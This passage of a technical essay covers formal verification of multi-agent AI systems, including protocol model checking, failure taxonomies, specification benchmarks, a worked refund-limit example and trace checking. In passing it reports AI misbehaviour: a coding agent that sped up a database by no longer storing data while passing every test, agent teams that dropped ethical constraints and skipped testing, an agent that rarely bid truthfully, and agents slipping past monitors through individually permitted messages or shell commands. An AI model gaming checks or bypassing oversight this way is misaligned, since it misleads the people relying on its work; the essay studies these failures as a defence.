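If A claims the order and then crashes, B finds the claim and stops, and the customer gets nothing. This breaks a liveness property, although `PaidOnce` still holds. The company could let claims expire after ten minutes, but if A was only slow, it might pay after B has taken over. The payment service must therefore check, in the same step as the payment, that the payer still holds the claim and that nobody has paid yet.

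Agents that wait for each other can deadlock. Suppose each refund also changes the customer's store credit, so an agent has to claim both the order and the credit account, and waits if another agent holds either. Agent A claims the order while agent B claims the account. Each then waits for the other to release its claim, and neither ever pays the refund. This cannot happen if all agents claim the order before the account.

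Locks also take time and money. Khan found that agents used 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens when they had to lock data before starting work. When they worked in parallel and a result was rejected if its data had changed, they used about 8% more tokens on one workload.

### How TraceFix repairs a protocol

Few teams will work through such cases by hand for seven agents. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the coordination protocol and uses TLC to find its errors.

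The model first turns an English description of the task into a list of agents, shared resources and channels. A channel is a queue that carries named types of message from one agent to another. Ordinary software rejects the list if, for example, a channel leads to an agent that does not exist.

The model then writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal as a series of steps such as sending a message or taking a lock. If an agent may either approve a document or ask for changes, the protocol contains both options and TLC tries both.

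TLC checks four safety properties: two agents never hold the same lock, the agents never reach a deadlock, no finished agent still holds a lock, and no message remains unread when all have finished. To keep the search finite, the model normally allows at most three waiting messages per channel. If TLC finds a run that violates a property, the language model receives that run, edits the protocol and resubmits it.

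In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. In the first draft of the protocol, the analyst quit after answering one request from each researcher. If the reviewer then asked a researcher for revisions, the researcher requested new figures that never came. The reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC found this error in a run of 97 steps. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps working until every researcher has reported being done. After a second repair, for a similar error, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no further problem.

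Once a protocol passes, software copies each agent's part into its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list does not allow.

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in 16 families, with three levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6's first protocol passed for 30 tasks, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 tasks passed after one to four repairs each. Of the 29 repairs, 20 fixed deadlocks. Tasks that used only locks never needed a repair, probably because claiming locks in a fixed order is a textbook technique. The difficult cases combined messages with retries. Each final check took at most a minute.

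In five cases the search took too long, and the repair reduced the number of waiting messages or simplified the retries, so the final check covers only the simplified protocol. Teams using this method should compare such repairs with the original task, because removing a retry is the simplest way to eliminate an error in it.

### From a checked protocol to finished work

Xia and colleagues also ran the tasks with small OpenAI models from 2025, and made some tools fail deliberately. The results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row, were:

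| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompts, without the monitor's list of allowed messages | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Central program that handles all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room without locks | 29.3% | 32.6% |

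In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The central program prevented the most deadlocks and livelocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, which left many runs just short of completion. The chat room is a weak baseline because its agents had no locks, and 61.2% of their tool calls requested a resource that another agent was using.

A separate test of 15 tasks measured the benefit of model checking, which the table does not show because agents in both of the top rows had the checked protocol. With the monitor running in both cases, protocols that had failed TLC's check led to deadlock or livelock in 31.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for repaired protocols. Average completion of the objectives rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the repairs remove real errors. However, repairs help only when the first draft fails the check, and 30 of the 48 tasks had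 first drafts that needed no repair, so the average benefit over all tasks is probably smaller.

Some runs got stuck even though they used a checked protocol, which has no deadlocks within the limits of the search. One reason is livelock, which TLC did not check for. The other is that the monitor enforces only which messages an agent may send and which locks it may take, not the order of steps, so an agent can depart from the protocol through a series of individually permitted messages.

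### Task states that nobody checked

A2A gives every task a state, and a team can write rules about how states may change. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines a more detailed life cycle for the sub-tasks that a host agent gives to other agents and tools. A sub-task can be waiting for other sub-tasks, ready, sent to an agent, in progress or completed. If it fails, it can be retried, sent to a fallback agent or marked as a permanent error. Users can also cancel it.

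They state 14 rules for this life cycle and 16 for the host agent in temporal logic. One rule is that every sub-task eventually ends:

AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED}))

AG means "in every reachable state", and AF means "eventually, whatever happens next". Under one rule, a sub-task can become completed only if it was in progress before.

Allegrini and colleagues report no run of a model checker. They leave to future work the step of deriving models from code and checking them. A check would have been worthwhile, because three of the rules for the host agent conflict:

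- Every request from a user eventually gets a response.
- The host starts a sub-task only after completion of all sub-tasks it depends on.
- The host responds only after it has started every sub-task.

Suppose a refund consists of an identity check followed by a payment, and the identity check fails permanently. The host cannot start the payment, so it cannot respond, and the customer waits forever. The rules are compatible only if such a check never fails permanently, or if the host removes the payment from its plan, which no rule requires. Each rule looks sensible alone, but a model with two sub-tasks would be enough to reveal the conflict.

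### Checking messages instead of designs

A team can also check messages as they pass between agents instead of modeling the whole system. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, do this for bargaining and auctions over A2A and MCP. Their software checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other side receives it. They call this "much lighter-weight than full model checking", but these checks cover only the current run. They can stop an invalid offer, whereas TLC can show before deployment that some sequence of valid offers leaves both sides waiting.

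Two language models each completed 30 trials per condition. In free conversation, they reached a deal in about 97% and 93% of trials, or roughly one and two failures out of 30. With a fixed protocol, both always reached a deal. Checking the messages could not improve that rate, but it made the outcomes less variable. When three agents tried to divide goods fairly, they succeeded in only 4.2% of trials.

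The researchers' auction gives bidders no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. One model bid its true value every time, but the other did so in only 3.3% of trials. The researchers could tell because they had written the values into the prompts. In a real auction, the software would receive only the bids, so it could not check whether agents were following a rule to bid truthfully. FIPA's rules about beliefs have the same defect.

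### What share of failures a coordination model could catch

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. The grouping below is a judgement about which of these a model of messages, locks and task states could detect. The percentages are shares of all recorded failures.

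| What a coordination model can do | Kinds of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure from the sequence of steps | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), stopping too early (6.2%), restarting the conversation (2.2%) | 36.5% |
| Require a step, but not its quality | Missing or incomplete checks of the result (8.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), leaving one's role (1.5%), withholding information (0.9%) | 19.3% |
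| Very little | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), disobeying the task (11.8%), checking the result wrongly (9.1%), drifting off the task (7.4%), losing earlier context (2.8%) | 44.3% |

So a coordination model could directly catch at most a little over a third of these failures, and a particular tool may catch far fewer. TraceFix's four properties mainly address agents stopping too early, which accounts for 6.2% of the total. Xia and colleagues do not check for endless repetition because a reviewer may have good reasons to reject a document many times. A team could limit the number of attempts, but the limit would sometimes stop useful work.

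MAST probably understates the danger of races like the double refund. Khan searched 600 of its recorded runs for agents that had acted on outdated data and found none, but notes that current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. A company's agents do compete for shared data if they all write to one ledger.

In the systems MAST is based on, the agents also share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different parties and keep their data private, and lists failures that have no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs. A model of the messages between agents cannot correct a misleading description on an agent card.

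### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Agents can also coordinate without deadlocks or races and still produce a worse result than one agent alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that agents working on narrow parts of a problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They asked either one agent or a team of agents, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had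 sepsis, so reaching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least 1,445 dollars. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which mattered more.

A company cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. With two weaker models, the gap was 1 and 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, at 3 points.

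In the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. This difference fell to 18.4 points after controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, and to 3.9 points after also controlling for whether anyone had noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

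A formal rule can require a test of the complete program before release:

□(release ⇒ ◆tested)

This rule is easy to enforce, but testing alone accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. The harness can read the share of cases a program catches, so a stricter rule could block the release of any program that catches less than 95%. Before writing that rule, the company would have to decide that catching cases matters more than cost.

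Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to improve the teams. Group chats and mutual reviews did not help reliably. When the project manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with the programmers, the score in the sepsis task rose by an average of 15 points, though the benefit varied across models. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, added 26 points. Doing both added 32 points and was the most reliable option in both programming tasks.

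The specification was in English, so the study does not show that a formal one would have worked better. The specification seems to have made programmers more cautious within their own parts of the program without making them test the whole more often. That fits Helwer's experience with human teams, where a specification had little effect once nobody was responsible for using it. A coordination model can require an agent to serve as safety lead, receive the test results and have permission to act on them. All the models in the study were versions of Claude, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

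## Checking that a formal rule says what was meant

The refund limit, the data labels and the locks between agents protect a company only if their formulas mean what the company intended. AI can now write such formulas, and prove things about them, far more cheaply than people can, which removes one old barrier to formal specification but not all of them.

### Cheap proofs

Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company's agents produced in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and one person would have needed almost 300 years to formalize it at the rate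 estimated in 2009, a week per textbook page.

Proofs about software have also become easier to produce. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The 180 million lines are about 900 times as many as in the seL4 proof, although length is a poor measure of a proof's value.

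Many people hope that formal verification will become a normal part of programming. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, wants to combine the creativity of AI with the rigour of formal specification and proof. Ammann (2026) describes a British research programme with a similar aim and argues that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, suggests that proofs could speed up AI programming, presumably because an agent can rewrite code freely as long as the proof still holds.

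Lorica's example is lean-zip, a data compression program whose main requirement is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. Nobody disputes this, and it fits on one line. The same is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries before anyone proved it, so the agents only had to find a proof that would pass a computer check.

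Frank Dickson, an analyst in CBINEWS' report on Greenlight, says most company rules sit in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. Another analyst in the report, Shashi Bellamkonda, adds that the security, legal, communications and finance departments all need a say. Varun Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at AWS, told a 2026 conference that the first engineering task is to write down what "correct" means, according to AI Engineer (2026).

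A proof cannot show that a program violates a requirement nobody stated. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed every test, and it would also have been proved correct if the specification had covered only what the tests did.

Formal verification is therefore most likely to become mainstream for compression, cryptography and other software with short, agreed requirements. Much everyday programming deals with confusing screens, suppliers who change their interfaces and customers who don't yet know what they want. Making proofs easier helps little with these problems. Agent systems fall in between. The rule "No refund above 500 dollars without approval" is short enough to formalise, but somebody still has to find out whether it is the rule the company wants.

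### Translating English into logic

Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a planning language had the right meaning. Their abstract does not name the models, but the lower figure is the result *Planetarium* (2024) reported for GPT-4o, a model from that year.

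*Planetarium* tests translation into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a language for describing a starting situation and a goal so that a planning program can work out the steps between them. The problems come from three toy worlds that planning researchers have used for years. In one, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4o produced a valid and seemingly correct description in 94.4% of cases, but a correct one in only 24.8%.

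Nearly three-quarters of the translations that looked right were wrong. A syntax error is fairly harmless, because the planner rejects the file. But if the goal in the English text is to have the red block on the blue one and the translation reverses them, the planner finds a valid plan for the wrong goal.

These numbers are old and come from three small worlds and a simple subset of the language. Current models probably do much better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in narrow domains. The gap between valid and correct is the more lasting result, since a company's tools check only whether a rule is valid. The researchers could count the wrong translations because they knew the right answer to every problem, but a company translating its refund policy has no such answers to check against.

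### Modelling real systems in TLA+

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, giving language models the code of eleven real systems and asking for a TLA+ specification of each. The simplest system was a spinlock, a lock that waiting threads keep trying to take until it is free. The larger ones included Etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent across several machines.

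Software graded each specification in four stages. It checked the syntax, ran the specification in the TLC model checker, compared it with recorded runs of the real system, and tested whether it satisfied a list of invariants and liveness properties. Each model had five attempts per system, and the best one counted. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, scored as follows:

| System and method | Syntax | Actions that ran without errors | Agreement with the real system | Properties satisfied |
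|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, written directly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft, written directly | 100% | 25% | 7.69% | 69.23% |
| Etcd Raft, translated from the code statement by statement | 100% | 66.67% | 15.38% | 92.31% |

None of the other three models got as far as the last two stages on Etcd Raft.

A specification can disagree with the real system almost everywhere and still satisfy most of the properties, because a specification in which very little happens violates few safety properties. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason poorly about time. The models often left out fairness assumptions, which state that a step that remains possible will eventually happen. The refund specification has none either, so it could not guarantee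 that an approved refund is ever paid.

Newer models write almost perfect syntax. A 2026 article by the benchmark's team for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, reports averages of around 46% for agreement with the real system and 41% for the properties. The weakest model satisfied 16% of the properties, while Gemini 3.1 satisfied 81%.

The team calls the typical error "textbook modeling". When it asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft, the result resembled the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. Claude Sonnet made two such errors with ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes:

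- A real server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The specification collected all votes in a set, as textbooks often do, so an old vote still counted after a server had changed its mind.
- A real server that receives a message from a later round of voting first moves to that round and then processes the message. The specification ignored such messages, so it left out situations that occur in every election.

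Both errors would be easy to make with refunds. `paid` is also a set, so the double refund by two agents went undetected until the specification counted payments.

These scores are for a language model writing a specification largely on its own. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the code and run the tools, already do this well, according to the same article. Specula, an agent specialised in TLA+, gets full marks on every current task. The team that reports this result built both Specula and the benchmark, so success on unfamiliar systems would be better evidence. Even so, AI can probably now write a faithful description of most systems of this size, if it has tools and recorded runs to check its work against.

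The benchmark's designers supplied the properties for each system, and a language model only adapted them to the names in each specification. The scores therefore don't measure whether AI can decide which properties should hold, which is the hardest part for a company with a refund policy.

### Specifications copied from code

A company with working software might ask a language model to read the code and write down the rules it follows. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong, taken from a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. One function checks whether a word is a reserved keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. The letter n is not among them, so the compiler fails to recognise the keyword `nullptr`.

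When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function alone, it made the 16 characters part of the requirement. The function satisfies that specification, so a verifier would find no error.

FM-Agent instead derives each function's specification largely from how the rest of the program uses it. It works from the top of the program down. For each function, a language model looks at what the callers pass in and what they do with the result, and also uses general knowledge such as the C standard. This time the specification required the function to recognise the standard keywords, which exposed the bug.

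FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested. It reports a suspected bug only after a test has triggered it, so this is good evidence that the method finds real errors. The method doesn't prove the rest of the code correct, because the specifications are in English and a language model does the reasoning. A function's callers may also share its mistake.

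If a programmer typed 5000 instead of 500 in the refund harness, a specification derived from the harness would contain 5000 too. A rule drafted from the agent's logs is no safer. If the agent has been paying large refunds in small instalments for months, the rule will probably allow that. The company's handbook is more like FM-Agent's callers, since it records what people expected before anyone wrote the code.

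A specification should copy the code when its purpose is to describe that code, as in SysMoBench. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a description may not capture what the design was supposed to do.

### What Greenlight's checks can catch

Dickson objects that Greenlight's mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

Its conflict checks and previews of blocked calls catch some wrong rules. If two rules conflict, at least one is probably a mistake, and a preview lets staff spot a rule that is too strict.

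A rule that is too lax is harder to spot by reviewing blocked calls or looking for conflicts between rules, because the calls it wrongly allows are not blocked and it may not conflict with any other rule. Greenlight can search every order of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, but it needs a rule to check them against.

AWS seems to expect that people will have to supply the missing knowledge. Millward reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting and technology partners that customers "need your help", and mentioned the partners' knowledge of the customers' business. Relying on partners may work well if the customer's own staff take part. Helwer's clients also hired an outsider to write their specifications, and probably never looked at them again.

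### Testing the refund rule with examples

Suppose the refund company owes a customer 800 dollars for order 1182, and the agent pays 450 dollars on Monday and 350 on Tuesday. Nobody approves either payment. The rule from the TLA+ specification allows this, because it looks at each refund separately:

```
Rule  ≜  ∀ r ∈ paid : r.amount > 500 ⇒ r ∈ approved
```

The company surely meant to prevent it. Four checks could have exposed the problem before the agent handled any money, and none needs a specialist for more than a few days.

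The cheapest is a list of examples. Someone who knows the policy, ideally a person who deals with fraud, writes down cases with the right answer to each before seeing the formula:

| Case | What staff expect | What `Rule` does |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars, no approval | Allow | Allows |
| 501 dollars, no approval | Refuse | Refuses |
| 800 dollars, approved | Allow | Allows |
| 450 and then 350 dollars on one order, no approval | Refuse the second payment | Allows both |
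| 450 dollars on one order and 350 on another, same customer, no approval | Staff disagree | Allows both |

Someone who writes the formula thinking of the rule as a limit on single refunds will write examples like the first three, and the formula passes all of those. The person or language model that drafted the formula should therefore not be the only one to write examples.

The last case is a question for a manager rather than an error in the formula, and it is better to ask now than after a customer discovers how the system handles it. Suppose the manager decides that the limit applies to each order.

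### Rules that are true for empty reasons

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A rule about refunds above 500 dollars therefore holds in any model that contains no such refund, however bad the design is. Logicians call this vacuous truth. To guard against it, the team temporarily adds an invariant that ought to fail:

```
NoLarge  ≜  ∀ r ∈ paid : r.amount ≤ 500
```

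The model checker should produce a run in which a large, approved refund goes out. If it finds no such run, `Rule` has passed without applying to anything.

For split payments, the corresponding test is to check the claim that no order ever receives two refunds. Suppose the team tries this with two refunds of 400 dollars on order 1182. The claim should fail, but it holds, because the specification stores refunds in a set, which keeps only one copy of identical items. The team learns that its specification cannot represent two equal refunds on the same order. Giving each refund its own number fixes this.

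The team can then write the rule the manager wants:

```
Unapproved(o)  ≜  {r ∈ paid : r.order = o ∧ r ∉ approved}

SplitRule      ≜  ∀ o ∈ Orders : Sum(Unapproved(o)) ≤ 500
```

`Sum` adds up the amounts. In words, the refunds that go out without approval come to at most 500 dollars for each order. In a model with just two possible refunds, of 450 and 350 dollars on the same order, the existing design has 34 reachable states. `Rule` holds in all of them, but only vacuously. `SplitRule` fails in the one state where both refunds have gone out and neither has approval. The payment needs a stricter guard:

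```
Pay(r)  ≜  verified ∧ r ∈ requested ∧ r ∉ paid
           ∧ (r ∈ approved ∨ r.amount + Sum(Unapproved(r.order)) ≤ 500)
           ∧ paid′ = paid ∪ {r}
```

This leaves 33 reachable states, and `SplitRule` holds in all of them. `SplitRule` also makes the old rule unnecessary, since a single unapproved refund above 500 dollars would already violate it. This is true only if no refund is negative. A refund of minus 300 dollars would lower the total and allow another 300 dollars in unapproved refunds, so the tool's input schema should accept only positive amounts.

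### Deliberate errors

A rule that passes every check may be correct, or it may be too weak to fail. To find out which, the team puts errors into the design on purpose and runs the model checker again. Programmers call this mutation testing when they do it to code. With possible refunds of 350, 450 and 800 dollars on one order, the results are:

| Error in `Pay` | `Rule` | `SplitRule` |
|---|---|---|
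| No condition on amount or approval | Fails | Fails |
| 5000 instead of 500 | Fails | Fails |
| Earlier refunds on the order ignored | Holds | Fails |
| No identity check | Holds | Holds |
| No refund ever paid | Holds | Holds |

A rule should fail when the design contains an error that the rule is meant to prevent. The third row shows the weakness of the original rule. In the fourth row, neither rule fails because neither mentions identity, so the company needs a separate invariant for it. The last row shows the familiar weakness of safety properties. A liveness property would catch that error, and so would the examples that staff expect the system to allow.

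### Reading the rule back

In the remaining check, someone who has not seen the English policy reads the formula and writes in plain words what it allows and forbids. For the original rule, that person might write, "Each refund above 500 dollars needs approval. The agent may pay any number of smaller refunds without asking." A manager would probably object to the second sentence at once. Policies written for people mostly state what is forbidden, so it is worth insisting that the reader also describe what the rule allows.

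A language model can do this quickly, but it should work from the formula alone. If it has seen the policy, it may repeat the policy. A person with authority over refunds then has to compare the two texts, because only that person can say what the company meant.

The new rule also has unexpected consequences. It allows refunds of up to 500 dollars without approval on every order, so a customer with ten orders could receive 5,000. Approved refunds don't count towards this limit, so if a staff member approves a full refund of 800 dollars, the agent may still pay another 500 on the same order. The company evidently needs another rule, that refunds never exceed the price of the order, but nobody thought of it until somebody described what the formula permits.

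The rule also has to survive its move to the gateway. In Cedar, the condition could look like this:

```
when {
  context.verified &&
  (context.approved ||
   context.input.amount + context.unapproved_total <= 500)
};
```

The harness has to take `unapproved_total` from the company's ledger because a temporal rule in Dogwood looks back over a single session and at most 24 hours, so it could miss Monday's payment. Testers should therefore run the Monday and Tuesday example against the finished system as well as the formula.

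These judgements go out of date when the policy changes. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes a partial remedy for checks that software cannot do by itself. An agent makes the judgement and saves a file with the material it used and its reasons. Each time somebody changes the project, software confirms that the file exists and that the material has not changed. The software cannot assess the reasons, but other agents can review them later and may find something the first one missed.

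The refund company could keep such a file for every rule, with the policy clause, the formula, the examples and the name of the manager who decided that the limit applies to each order. If someone later edits the clause, the check fails until a person looks at the formula again.

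## Keeping the running system in line with its specification

The refund company's corrected rule limits unapproved refunds to 500 dollars per order, and its corrected design obeys that rule. Customers deal with the running system, however, which may not match the design. Ter Beek and colleagues note that a proof shows that a system is correct only "at the level of abstraction that it is presented", and everything below that level is an assumption. For example, Raft has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports errors in programs that implement Raft. Antithesis sells software testing, but independent researchers have found the same problem.

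### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of the refund rule depends on at least four assumptions about the running system:

| Assumption | How it could fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund passes the enforcement point | A programmer adds a second payment tool that contacts the bank directly | Compare the bank's list of payments with the harness's log every day |
| Tools do what they report | The payment service pays but reports a failure, so the agent pays again | Make test copies of the tools fail, answer late and answer twice |
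| Identities are right | `verify_identity` accepts an impostor, or staff share the account that approves refunds | Try wrong customer details and expired staff accounts |
| The specification matches the deployed version | The specification limits refunds per order, but the harness still checks each refund separately | Record version numbers and replay the log |

The assumption about the enforcement point is especially doubtful when an agent can run shell commands, because a single command may reach the bank without using any of the governed tools.

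The identity assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose `verify_identity` looks customers up in a database, and its programmer made it return "verified" whenever the database does not answer, so that an outage would not annoy honest customers. During an outage, an impostor asks for 300 dollars. The company wants this to be true:

□(refund ⇒ ◆genuine)

Here `genuine` means that the customer really is who they claim to be. The harness cannot observe that, so the company's identity rule refers to the tool's result instead:

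□(refund ⇒ ◆verified)

This rule implies the desired one only under a further assumption:

□(verified ⇒ genuine)

The identity tool is outside the model, so no proof about the harness can establish this assumption. The gateway permits the impostor's refund, and the log looks the same as it would for an honest customer. The company has to test the tool itself, including with the database switched off. It could also require the tool to return a reference number from the database lookup, which the tool would not have during an outage.

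### Where verified systems went wrong

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and clients | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
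| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool stopped reading the verifier's output before the message that the prover had crashed, and so accepted incorrect programs |

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The comparison is rough because those systems are much larger and have many more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

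An earlier test of 11 C compilers with random programs had a similar result. It exposed more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Several of these 11 were in the part that first reads a program, which nobody had verified at the time, and some came from an incomplete description of the processor. The testers found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where all the other compilers had some. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the unverified part.

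A team with a verified core should therefore focus much of its testing on the code around it. In the three distributed systems, this code was typically only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues tested these boundaries by duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes and giving the verifier programs it should reject. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Some of the bugs could easily occur in a refund harness:

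- Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not handle line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in the first. A harness that pastes an order number into a database query has the same weakness, and the language model supplies the order number.
- Chapar applied an old update again if the network delivered it twice. A harness that retries a payment after losing the reply can pay twice.
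- Verdi treated any failure to open its snapshot file as proof that no snapshot existed. A harness that treats a failed ledger lookup as "no earlier refunds" would forget Monday's 450 dollars.

### Checking recorded runs

Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, describes the agreement between code and specification with two sets. B_spec contains every run the specification allows, and B_impl contains every run the real system can produce. A safety rule that holds in all of B_spec also holds in the real system if:

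B_impl ⊆ B_spec

Trace checking tests whether a running system follows its specification, one run at a time. Software records what the system did, and a model checker determines whether the specification allows it. A pass shows only that the recorded runs followed the specification.

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes how two engineers at the database company MongoDB tried and failed to check the database server against an existing TLA+ specification of how its copies agree on which writes are permanent. The server does many things at once, and the engineers needed about a month to find places in the code where they could record a consistent set of variables.

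The specification also simplified too much. For example, it assumed there was never more than one leader, but the real server briefly allows two. One randomised test violated the specification after four steps because of an error the team already knew about, which left the remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. The engineers added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines, and model-checking time rose from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. Only one of the five handwritten tests they tried produced a run that the specification allowed. They stopped after 10 weeks because they expected every further specification to take almost as much work.

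Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) had more success at Microsoft, as they report in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. The framework (CCF) is a 63,000-line C++ platform for cloud applications shared by parties that do not trust each other. Adding the logging took about a day. Getting most of the traces to match took about two engineer-months, partly because the team had to extend the TLC model checker. A second, simpler specification took one engineer-week. Trace checking is now part of the automatic tests that accompany changes to the code.

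The whole effort, which also included model checking and close reading of the code, exposed six serious bugs before they affected customers. In one case, trace checking showed that a number the specification kept constant could fall in the real system. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code, and a simulation then found a 34-state run in which a server wrongly marked data as permanent. They turned this run into a 150-line test, which reproduced the bug in the code. Existing tests had already triggered another of the six bugs but passed because their checks were too weak.

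Unlike the MongoDB engineers, the CCF team let TLC fill in events missing from the log, such as lost messages. Let T be the set of runs consistent with the log and S the set of runs the specification allows. The trace passes if at least one run belongs to both:

T ∩ S ≠ ∅

Davis recalls that MongoDB's engineers knew of this option but worried it would miss bugs. Their worry is justified if the rule depends on the missing information.

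### What the refund log must contain

Suppose the company has put the limit per order into its specification but forgotten to update the harness. The agent pays 450 dollars on Monday and 350 on Tuesday:

| Line | Event | Refund | Order | Amount | Unapproved total before | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | – | – | – | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Request | 1 | 1182 | 450 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Pay | 1 | 1182 | 450 | 0 | Yes |
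| 4 | Request | 2 | 1182 | 350 | 450 | Yes |
| 5 | Pay | 2 | 1182 | 350 | 450 | No, the total would be 800 |

The replay fails at line 5 and so reveals the outdated harness. If the log left out order numbers, TLC could assume that the refunds belonged to different orders and accept the run. If it left out approvals, TLC could assume that a staff member had approved the second refund. The company should therefore record every fact that the rule mentions:

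| Field | Use in the replay |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | Puts events from several agents in order, even if their clocks disagree |
| Conversation and customer | Links each identity check to the right refunds |
| Type of event | Selects the matching action, such as `Request` or `Pay` |
| Refund number, order and amount | Identifies the refund and allows the total to be calculated |
| Tool result and its source | Distinguishes a completed payment from an attempted one |
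| Approver and approved refund | Updates `approved` |
| Versions of the specification, policy, harness, tools and language model | Selects the right specification and helps to find the cause of a failure |

The harness, not the language model, should write these entries. It should save each entry in the same database transaction as the change it describes. Otherwise another agent might react to a payment before the payment appears in the log, and the replay would show the events in the wrong order. The replay does not need the customer's messages or the model's replies, so the company can leave them out of the log.

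Trace checking should be much easier for the company than it was for MongoDB, because the company's specification has only a few variables and the harness already handles each change to them.

### Testing against a simpler version

Amazon's Cedar team checks its production code against a simpler program that does the same job. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the simpler version is about 1,700 lines in the proof language Lean, and the production version is about 15,700 lines of Rust. The team proves properties of the Lean version, such as that a matching `forbid` rule always takes precedence. Software then generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any difference in the results. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day.

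The team considered two stronger alternatives. One was to run the Lean version in production, but that would have made the software hard to debug and maintain. The other was to prove the Rust code correct, but the tools for this could not yet handle enough of the language.

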